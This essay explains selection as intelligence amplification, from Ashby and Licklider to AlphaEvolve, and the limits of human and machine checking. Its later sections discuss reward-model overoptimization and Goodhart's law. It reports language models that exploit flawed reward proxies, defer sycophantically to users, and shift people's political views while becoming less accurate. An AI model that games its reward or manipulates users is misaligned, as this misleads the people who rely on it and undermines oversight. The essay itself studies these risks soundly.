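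*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had initially failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, it lost the ability to solve more and more others. Training only on the hardest problems, those where none of eight attempts succeeded, raised coverage above the base model's on two difficult tests. So the fall in coverage that Yue and colleagues observed may come from training too long on problems a model can already solve, and it can hide real gains.

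The dispute continues. *AGPO* (2026) describes the training as amplifying correct paths that already exist, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims gains beyond the base model from curriculum training, which controls the order in which a model is given easier and harder problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what "already exist" means. A language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, so in a sense it already contains every solution, just as Ashby's cubic centimetre of air does. Yue and colleagues recognized this and kept to practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. A solution that turns up once in a billion attempts is not available to anyone who can make only a thousand. If training raises its frequency to one in ten, training has in practice added a solution, even though it only changed probabilities.

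Small changes can accumulate. Practice on easy problems may make slightly harder ones reachable, and solving those may bring still harder ones within reach. Natural selection built the eye by preserving small improvements. Some sequence of mutations led from the first cells to the eye, but that doesn't mean the eye was already available to those cells. The experiments suggest that the training methods of 2025 mostly made small and medium-sized models better at finding solutions already within practical reach, but they don't establish a limit on what longer or better training could do.

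### Which part is scarce?

Ashby wrote that nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas. The mathematics experiment of 2024 supports him, since the model produced the right answer to almost every problem, but no available method could reliably pick it out from the model's other answers. The history of matrix multiplication is evidence against him, because mathematicians could have checked a method with 48 multiplications at any time since 1969, but they had none to check. Where a quick and reliable test exists, good candidates are scarce. Counting a language model's training as selection would preserve Ashby's definition of intelligence, but not his contrast between having ideas and rejecting them.

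People also supply much of the selection before the search begins. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. It found the best published answer in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three when the prompt just stated the problem. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist used it. In one case, telling it that a smaller set of points was possible led it to find sets it had missed without the hint. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

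The clearest case is an inequality from Fourier analysis, a branch of mathematics, where the aim is to make a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and Gideoni and colleagues matched that with ShinkaEvolve and both of their simple methods. They then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. All three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, improving on 0.3523 by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had. Krippendorff had complained that Ashby attended to choosing among alternatives and neglected the work of drawing them up, and on this problem that work made far more difference than the choice of search method.

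## People choose the goals, machines find the means

A specialist who rewrites a problem so that a program can search it better is doing part of the search. Ashby hoped for a cleaner division of labour, in which people say what they want and a machine finds out how to get it. The idea is attractive because it promises help with problems nobody can solve while leaving people in charge of the result. We can set out the argument for it in steps:

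1. Solving a problem means selecting an answer from the possibilities.
2. Deciding what counts as an answer is also a selection, but a much smaller one, which people can make.
3. A machine can make the larger selection.
4. People can tell whether the machine has succeeded, either with a test or by looking at the result.
5. So people can govern outcomes that none of them could have found.

Step 1 holds when someone can state the possibilities in advance, and step 3 holds when the machine has enough information and time. Steps 2 and 4 are claims about people and are at least as doubtful.

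Ashby's 1956 paper, in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, applies the argument to a whole society. The machine has to find an organization that will be stable at his sample goal of fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. Naming these conditions is our selection. Ashby gave no figure for its size, but if we picked each of the three limits from 16 that we had considered, our choice took 3 × 4 = 12 bits. Singling out one complete plan in his planning example takes 6,644 bits. The machine's share would be genuine amplification, because its choice would depend on facts about the economy that we don't know. (The 12 bits leave out our decision to care about unemployment, crime and income in the first place, for which nobody could list the alternatives.)

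Ashby had given a more formal version in the *Introduction*, where he added a controller to his game of numbers and Greek letters. The controller names an outcome. The regulator sees both this order and the opponent's number, and picks the reply that produces the outcome. If the regulator never fails, the controller has complete control over the outcome, however the opponent plays. This also means that people can control only as much as their machine can deliver. If the regulator can produce only *a*, an order for *b* achieves nothing.

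An order of this kind is a message, and sending it takes information. Conant placed Ashby's paper *Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems* among Ashby's papers on information flows.

### Amplifiers and tools

Once people have set the goal, built Ashby's machine and connected it, the machine searches by "acting without further reference to the designer". In its basic form it searches the real economy, trying one state of society after another until the three conditions hold, so the population has to live through every state it rejects. Searching a model instead would avoid this, if a good enough model existed. In both cases the search stops when the machine's own sensor detects that the conditions hold, so nobody has to judge the result.

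In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He drew on a record of his own working hours in 1957, when he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. He spent several hours converting the figures, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that one man's record is slight evidence, but the example shows the kind of work he wanted computers to do.

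Licklider expected this division of labour to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. The partnership might last ten years or 500. He also wanted computers to help people formulate problems, since many are too hard to formulate without help, so even in 1960 the division between choosing goals and finding means was not sharp.

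The engineer Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, gave people an even more central role. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he wrote that colleagues had joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He first rejected the term because he wasn't trying to make anyone more intelligent, then accepted it with a different meaning. In his view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a person and the language, tools and methods that the person has learned to use.

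To show how much depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it had to be larger if he wanted to hurry. He suggested that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records and developed a different social structure, and that its people would have written fewer long arguments. He also imagined a better tool, a machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts into new ones. It would do none of the writer's thinking, but writers could write down their ideas in any order and rearrange them later, so they could manage more complicated trains of thought.

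If the person goes home for the night, Ashby's amplifier keeps working, while Engelbart's writing machine sits idle. This is an advantage if the search is long, since a person who takes part in every step slows it down. But Ashby's amplifier keeps searching for whatever its designer wanted at the start, while a writer using Engelbart's machine may realize as she rereads a draft that she wants to say something else, and can change her aim before going on.

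They also aim at different results. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it as far as he needs to, and derive solutions. Ashby promised only the solutions, so his machine could leave us with an economy that meets our three conditions without our understanding why it does.

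People now use AI in both ways. Someone who edits a letter with a chatbot, one paragraph at a time, is using a tool of Engelbart's kind. Once its users have written an evaluator and started a run, AlphaEvolve is much closer to Ashby's amplifier.

More recent advocates have worried about the limits of human attention. In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that human judgment set the direction for public decisions and AI supply the effort. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thinks the core weakness of democratic systems is a shortage of attention, because there are more decisions than voters can study. He rejects letting AI become the government, which he expects would produce rubbish while AI is weak and disaster once it is strong.

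One of Buterin's models is futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Citizens vote on how to measure national welfare, and traders bet on which policies would raise that measure. The government adopts the policies that the betting favours. Here a market finds the means, so the argument for letting people choose the goals and something else find the means doesn't depend on AI.

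In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, the writer Dan Davies (2026) returned to Ashby's own paper, crediting Richard O'Rourke's recent papers with bringing it out of the archives. On Davies's reading, people can build a machine that solves problems they couldn't solve themselves, if they can recognize a solution. The machine then needs only an efficient way to explore and present the possibilities.

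This differs from Ashby's requirement that people state their conditions before the search began. It is usually easier to recognize a good result than to define one. Most people can tell when a joke is funny, for example, but couldn't write down what makes it funny. However, recognition requires somebody to look at each candidate.

### What three conditions leave out

Many societies that nobody wants would satisfy Ashby's three conditions. The government could:

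- draft all the unemployed into the army, or set them to digging holes and filling them in;
- impose a permanent curfew, or stop classifying assaults by the police as crimes;
- print money until £500 a year no longer buys a week's food;
- order poor relatives to move in together, so that there are fewer families and each has a larger income;
- expel most of the population, since 100,000 unemployed and ten crimes are absolute numbers and a small enough country will hardly ever exceed them.

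Ashby also asked for a society that is *stable* at these conditions. If the machine found the one with the curfew, that society would restore itself after a disturbance, such as a protest.

The goal leaves much of the plan open. Suppose that only one plan in 10³⁰ meets all three conditions. Finding one is an impressive selection of about 100 bits, but 10¹⁹⁷⁰ plans still qualify. Of the 6,644 bits in a complete plan, people's stated wishes determine about 100, and the other 6,544 depend on which acceptable plan the machine reaches first. We won't mind about most of those, such as which of two identical factories gets the new lathe, but some will determine whether there are elections.

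Adding more conditions to the goal works for any failure that someone has foreseen, and laws and contracts grow longer for the same reason. But each added condition makes the choice of goal larger, and step 2 of the argument depends on that choice being small enough for people to make. Nobody can say when the list of conditions is complete.

*Futarchy and Unfriendly AI*, a blog post, challenges people who fear AI but admire futarchy. It points out that both involve trying to define our values and then "setting an indifferent optimizer to work on them", and asks why one should be dangerous and the other very good. A defender of futarchy could answer that its traders are humans who live in the country, that its effects arrive slowly, and that voters can change the measure at the next election. These are real differences, and they give people time to notice that something has gone wrong, but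 they don't make the original measure any better.

A better reply is that a machine can generate better candidates than Ashby imagined. His generator was a noisy vacuum tube trying social arrangements at random, and most arrangements that satisfy a short list of conditions by accident will be terrible. A language model that has learned from human writing would propose job centres, street lighting and tax credits long before it proposed expelling the population. Its training has already ruled out much of what we would never think to forbid, so the same three conditions leave fewer bad outcomes within easy reach. A person who asks a competent assistant to book "a cheap flight to Rome" can usually rely on this kind of shared background to get a flight to Italy rather than to Rome, New York. It is a separate question how well this protection holds up when a machine searches very hard for plans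 that score well.

People could also inspect the plan before anyone carries it out. They would reject the curfew, even though none of them had thought to mention it. So the argument is more plausible with both a stated goal and a human judge, as in Licklider's partnership, than with either alone, but much then depends on how good the judge is.

### Can people recognize a good answer?

Davies is optimistic about this. He calls the human brain a powerful engine for detecting wrongness, with special modules that evolved to notice such things as asymmetry and cheating. He thinks it does this much better than any program that can run on current silicon, and he would bet that the management problems of large organizations will stay intractable for AI. This is a guess, and he gives no measurements. Even if he is right about the brain, evolution gave us no special module for spotting a sign error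 in a long calculation.

A reviewer's errors matter more when good candidates are rare. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. From 10,000 candidates, she will accept 95 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only about one in six of those she accepts is good. Asking the machine for more candidates doesn't improve this proportion, and it gives her more to read. At ten minutes each, 10,000 candidates would take her most of a working year.

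She is 19 times as likely to accept a good candidate as a bad one, so her approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 19. In bits, that is log₂19, or a little over 4. A second reviewer who is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes would add another 4 bits, and about four in five of the candidates they both accepted would be good. If half the candidates were good to begin with, about 95% of those the first reviewer accepted on her own would be good. Human review therefore works well as the last stage of a selection that something else has nearly finished, but it can't do all the selection that Ashby's noisy generator would require.

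This assumes that a better machine's bad candidates are no harder to detect. That is doubtful, because a system that has learned to write like an expert also makes mistakes that look like an expert's work.

An (2025) argues in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* that judging quality is the critical bottleneck in working with AI, and that people who can't judge it can't use the tools well, however skilfully they write prompts. The direct evidence is thin, since it comes from informal observation of some 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, without controlled tasks or blind marking. An treats it as a source of hypotheses.

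Some better evidence seems to contradict the claim. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-service agents for *Generative AI at Work* (2025) and found that AI assistance raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled. If judgment were the bottleneck, we might expect skilled workers to gain the most. An answers that customer service is mostly routine, so the machine's suggestions are usually good and need little judging, whereas experts gain more on hard and unusual tasks. This agrees with the arithmetic of the reviewer. A single experiment that varied the difficulty of the task would make the answer more convincing, and An lists one among the studies still to do.

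An experiment on management consultants gives this view some support. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 consultants realistic business tasks, some with the help of GPT-4 and some without. The model helped on most tasks, but the researchers had designed one so that it would give a plausible wrong answer. On that task, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked alone. Many of them failed to notice the error even though they were professionals working in their own field.

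People may also misjudge how much a machine is helping them. In 2025 the research organization METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do tasks on software they knew well, with and without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The mistaken belief is more worrying, because people's judgment has not improved along with the tools.

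### Two heads and the better one

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better partner and to do harm when the AI was. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

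Suppose a program diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a doctor working alone 75%. Out of every 100 cases, the doctor overrules the program in 12, correcting a mistake in five and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in seven. Together they get 88% right, which is much better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the program alone. She helps only if she can tell when the program is wrong, and often she can't, since she is usually the less accurate of the two.

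The experiments in this analysis date from 2020 to 2023, before the current generation of AI systems. As the machines improve, adding a person will make the results worse on more tasks, unless people also get better at knowing when to defer to the machine.

This is a problem for step 4, but a smaller one than it may appear. The researchers in these experiments had already settled what counted as a good answer, so they were testing whether people help to find the means, a job the argument already gives to the machine. A person might give a poor second opinion on whether a scan shows a tumour and still be the only proper judge of whether to accept six months of unpleasant treatment. But most real decisions involve both goals and means. The patient has to rely on somebody's estimate of how well the treatment works, and if she rejects the machine's recommendation, an observer may not know whether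 she has different values or has misunderstood the odds.

### Letting a machine do the checking

When a problem has an exact criterion, people can also leave the checking to machines, as they have in mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof had some 300 pages and a large amount of computer code. After several years, a team of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it. Hales and a group of colleagues then rewrote the whole proof in a language that a proof-checking program can read. They finished in 2014, and the program confirmed every step.

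A reader no longer has to follow the proof to rely on the result. She has to trust the checking program, which is fairly short and which many people have examined, and make sure that the formal statement of the theorem, which fits on a page or so, matches what mathematicians mean by it. So a machine could produce proofs far faster than anyone can read them, and people would still know which ones were valid, provided somebody reads the statements.

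We can't use a formal check to decide whether a theorem is worth having, and most human problems have no formal check. We can test a program only for the faults we thought of, and Ashby's economic plans are even harder to check.

One compromise is to have machines help with the reviewing, for instance by asking a second program to list the flaws in the first one's proposals. A reviewer can often confirm in a minute an error that would have taken her a week to find. This shortens her work without replacing her judgment, so long as the second program doesn't share the first one's blind spots or merely agree with her. An notes that language models tend to defer to their users, so an expert's corrections improve the work while a novice's make it worse.

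### When the machine changes the goal

Licklider's diary gives a reason to doubt what we have assumed so far, that people's goals stay fixed while the machine looks for a way to meet them. He found that his choices of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work they would involve. With a computer to do the plotting, he would have tackled different questions. This influence seems harmless, and even welcome, but it means that his goals had depended on the means available to him.

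A machine can also influence people through language. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants tended to argue for that side and leaned the same way in a survey afterwards. The assistant was a means of expressing their views, but it also changed those views slightly.

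Deliberate persuasion can be stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers measured stated agreement after a conversation, not votes or settled ambitions.

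In Ashby's theory, two coupled systems come to rest only when each can accept the state of the other. If a person does the selecting, the search ends when she is satisfied, either because the machine has found a plan she already wanted or because she has come to want the plan it found. Someone who observes only that the search has stopped can't tell which happened. The designer therefore has to make sure that the machine gets no credit for changing her mind, which is difficult because an honest explanation of a good plan will also change her mind.

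People's goals have never been independent of their surroundings. Parents, teachers, newspapers and advertisers all shape them, yet we still consider our goals our own, and it would be foolish to demand goals that nothing has influenced. But we do distinguish between a friend who points out a consequence we had missed and a salesman who hides one. One reasonable test of an influence is whether the person would still endorse her new goal if she knew how she had come to have it. Another is whether she has other advisers. One bad newspaper among ten does limited harm, but millions of people may get their explanations from the same model.

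### Helping people to choose

If people struggle to state what they want, a machine might help them with that too. Public-spirited versions of this idea pair a generator with a selector, much as Ashby's amplifier does, but they search for statements of a goal.

The simplest method is to ask questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people about their preferences in three areas, one of which was the morality of stealing a loaf of bread. The model then predicted what each person would decide in new cases. It often predicted better from the interviews than from instructions people had written unaided, and people said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The study measured how well the model predicted people's answers soon after the interview, so it could not show whether the interview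 had uncovered a preference or helped to create one.

Choosing goals is harder for groups, because their members disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system for drafting statements that a divided group could support. Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members wrote criticisms, which the system used to draft a revised statement.

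Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the preference. The groups were less divided after the discussion than before. More than 5,000 people took part in the research, which makes it solid evidence about which statements people will endorse. But a group can agree on a policy that won't work, and the trial didn't measure whether the groups would have made better decisions, whether members still agreed a year later, or whether their agreed view rested on true beliefs.

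In Buterin's approach, people judge particular cases and machines work out the general rule. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation staff member, illustrates this with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but manages only 100. Competing programs each grade all 1,000, and the organizers favour the programs that agree best with the teacher on the 100. The foundation has held such competitions to divide money among open-source software projects and to identify accounts controlled by bots.

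The method makes good use of scarce attention and suits criteria that people can apply but can't define, but it has measurable limits. If the teacher only passes or fails each assignment, her 100 marks can supply at most 100 bits about her standards. Suppose the best program's marks differ from hers on five of those assignments. We would expect them to differ on about 5% of the remaining 900, or 45 assignments, but only if she picked her 100 at random and the programs had no information about which ones she picked. When the best program is chosen from a thousand, its score is probably due partly to luck, so the true figure is likely to be higher. And if the teacher tends to give good marks to long essays, perhaps because conscientious students write more, a program can match most of her marks by counting words.

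## What strong selection does to an imperfect criterion

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that machines might be very good at reaching the wrong goals, in the same year that Licklider proposed that people set the goals and computers do the routine work. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to conduct a push-button war. It would have to practise on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules of the game differed from what its country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won the game on points but destroyed the country.

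Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for us to intervene, we need to check beforehand that its purpose is what we "really desire".

Making more bottles is a reasonable goal. A foreman who pursues it mildly, by finding a way to make 5% more, will probably raise the factory's profits, but a machine that pursues it hard will get ruinous results. This adds to the problem with Ashby's three conditions for a good society, which left out much that people care about.

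### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The number of bottles is a proxy for profit, meaning something measurable that someone uses as the criterion instead. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several failures that are all called Goodhart's law. In its basic model, someone who can't observe the true goal accepts every state of the world in which a proxy reaches a threshold. This is Ashby's idea of a goal as a region, except that the proxy defines the boundary instead of the true goal. Raising the threshold makes the selection stronger.

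Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score is partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the tallest candidate will probably be better than average but is unlikely to be the best.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. For example, a basketball scout who had learned from ordinary players that taller is better would have ranked Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, above every other prospect, even though he needed leg braces to walk.

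Every inexact proxy is subject to the regressional form, but anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can allow for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the proxy may have worked in every case tried so far. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe failures in which someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.

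### The best of a thousand

Suppose we have 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We see only their scores, each of which is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

If we could choose by true value, the best of the 1,000 would on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the highest score, or 2.29.

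A true value of 2.29 is still in the top 2% of candidates. But choosing by true value from only about 55 candidates would have done as well, so most of the search was wasted because the score is noisy. With a million candidates, the winner's expected true value and expected error both rise to 3.44. Stronger selection still gives a better result, even though it also amplifies the error.

Someone who knows the size of the errors can halve every score and so avoid disappointment. This doesn't improve the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. Adjusting for error would improve the choice only if some scores were more reliable than others.

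The result changes if very large errors are possible. Suppose the scoring also has a rare fault that affects one candidate in 1,000, regardless of true value, and adds from 100 to many thousands of points to its score. If the fault affects any candidates, the one whose score it raises most wins, and that candidate's expected true value is about 0.

| Candidates | Chance that none is faulty | Winner's expected true value |
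|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 0 |

With 10,000 candidates, we would have done about as well picking one at random. An error distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful.

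In this example, the winner never becomes worse than an average candidate, because the fault affects good and bad candidates alike. In practice, large errors may well be more common among bad candidates. For instance, a government that falsifies its unemployment figures probably has other failings.

### How far selection moves the result

Engineers who work with language models call this method best-of-n. The model writes n answers, the second program, called a reward model, scores each one, and the answer with the highest score is selected. Researchers compare this with other ways of selecting, such as reinforcement learning, by measuring how far each moves the answers from what the model would have written without selection.

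The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the factor by which selection has raised the probability of each selected answer, and average the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n, give each possible answer a rank u between 0 (worst score) and 1 (best). An answer wins only if the other n − 1 answers all rank lower, so selection multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

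KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. That is less than the roughly 10 bits needed to single out one of 1,000 listed candidates, because the full factor of 1,000 applies only to an answer at the very top of the ranking, and most winners rank slightly lower.

This distance also limits how much selection can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true values are independent and normal, no method that moves the distribution by K nats can raise the average true value by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For 5.9 nats the limit is 3.44, and choosing the best of 1,000 by true value comes close, with a gain of 3.24. Because the limit grows only with the square root of K, even a perfect criterion brings diminishing returns.

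### Measuring the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used models from the GPT-3 family to measure what happens when answers are selected by an imperfect criterion. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters (adjustable values) and defined its scores as true quality. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with these smaller models as proxies and scored the selected answers with the large model.

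True quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-n: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

For a given proxy, α reflects the initial gain and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero gain at twice that value. If a proxy's peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

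Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because Gao and colleagues showed that with such errors, expected true quality always rises with the proxy's score, as it did in the example without faults. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal errors. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will then pick answers that are far too long.

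Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they remained useful under more selection. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, when a larger language model generated the answers, the peak came at almost the same distance as with a smaller one, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The study used GPT-4 to judge quality.

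Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound that accounts for the rise and fall. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of a good answer by at most

C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the language model rarely writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as the number of candidates, N, grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, because the selected answer is more likely to be a rare one whose score may be badly wrong. The best N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so reducing the error to a tenth multiplies the best N by only about 4.6. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model may do better.

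Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report a more alarming result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much like stopping at the peak of the curve. They make the strong claim that their results apply to any objective that present industrial methods produce. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed. People can change an objective if they notice the problem in time, though Wiener warned of machines too fast to allow this.

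### Stopping early and scoring cautiously

The simplest remedy is to select less. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping its training early. Knowing when to stop is hard because the proxy's scores don't show that the peak has passed.

Aouad and colleagues relate the stopping point to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their idealized model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. However cleverly someone uses the data, the result can't be better on average than the best of those 2M answers. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

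√(smaller of ln M and K)

where K is the distance in nats. Selecting beyond about ln M nats gains nothing and risks harm. For best-of-n, their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify between three and ten times as many candidates. The gain itself grows very slowly. Doubling it means quadrupling ln M, which would take a team from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true quality. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and ln M accounted for 99.0%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the returns from extra data diminish quickly.

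Another remedy, which researchers call pessimism, is to distrust unusual answers, since a reward model has had the least chance to learn about them. Huang and colleagues select answers by lottery instead of always choosing the highest score. Answers below a certain score have no chance of acceptance, and above it the chance rises linearly to certainty at the maximum possible score. Best-of-n can make a rare answer n times as likely, but the lottery raises any answer's probability by at most a fixed factor, however many candidates there are, so quality never drops below a guaranteed level as n grows.

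In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) thought this method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including good ones. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. They tested this with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

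| Test | Reward model at its best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model to select from 512 answers eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. The penalty helped on all three tests, although the researchers had trained its network only on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, however, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a bad criterion.

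One example suggests why the penalty works. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000. With the penalty, the answer fell to 996th, probably because it left out the final line that the instructions required. Checking for familiar form helps when bad answers look odd, but it does little to catch a wrong answer that looks ordinary. It may also reject a right answer that looks odd. AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications was unfamiliar to everyone, and a selector that penalized unfamiliar answers might have rejected it.

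### When the criterion is exact

That method could be trusted because a computer could multiply out the coefficients and confirm that it worked. When the score has no error, ε is zero in the bound that Huang and colleagues derived, so the term that grows with N disappears. They name passing a proof checker as one possible measure of true quality. If a checker accepts only valid proofs, trying a million more candidates may waste computation, but it can't replace a valid proof with an invalid one.

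This holds only for what the checker tests, so people still have to make sure the theorem is the one they meant. As with a human reviewer, a checker's errors matter more when good candidates are rare. If a bug lets through one in a billion invalid proofs, and only one in a trillion of the proofs a machine writes is valid, about 999 of every 1,000 accepted proofs will be wrong.

### How good is good enough?

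A criterion that only accepts or rejects must therefore accept bad candidates much more rarely than good ones turn up. Suppose good candidates are one in a million, the criterion accepts all of them, and we want 99% of accepted candidates to be good. The criterion may then accept no more than about one in 100 million bad candidates.

Testing can't easily establish such a low rate. If a criterion makes no mistakes on N randomly chosen bad candidates, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, we would have to test about 300 million bad candidates and find no mistakes. Our confidence in a proof checker therefore has to come mostly from understanding how it works.

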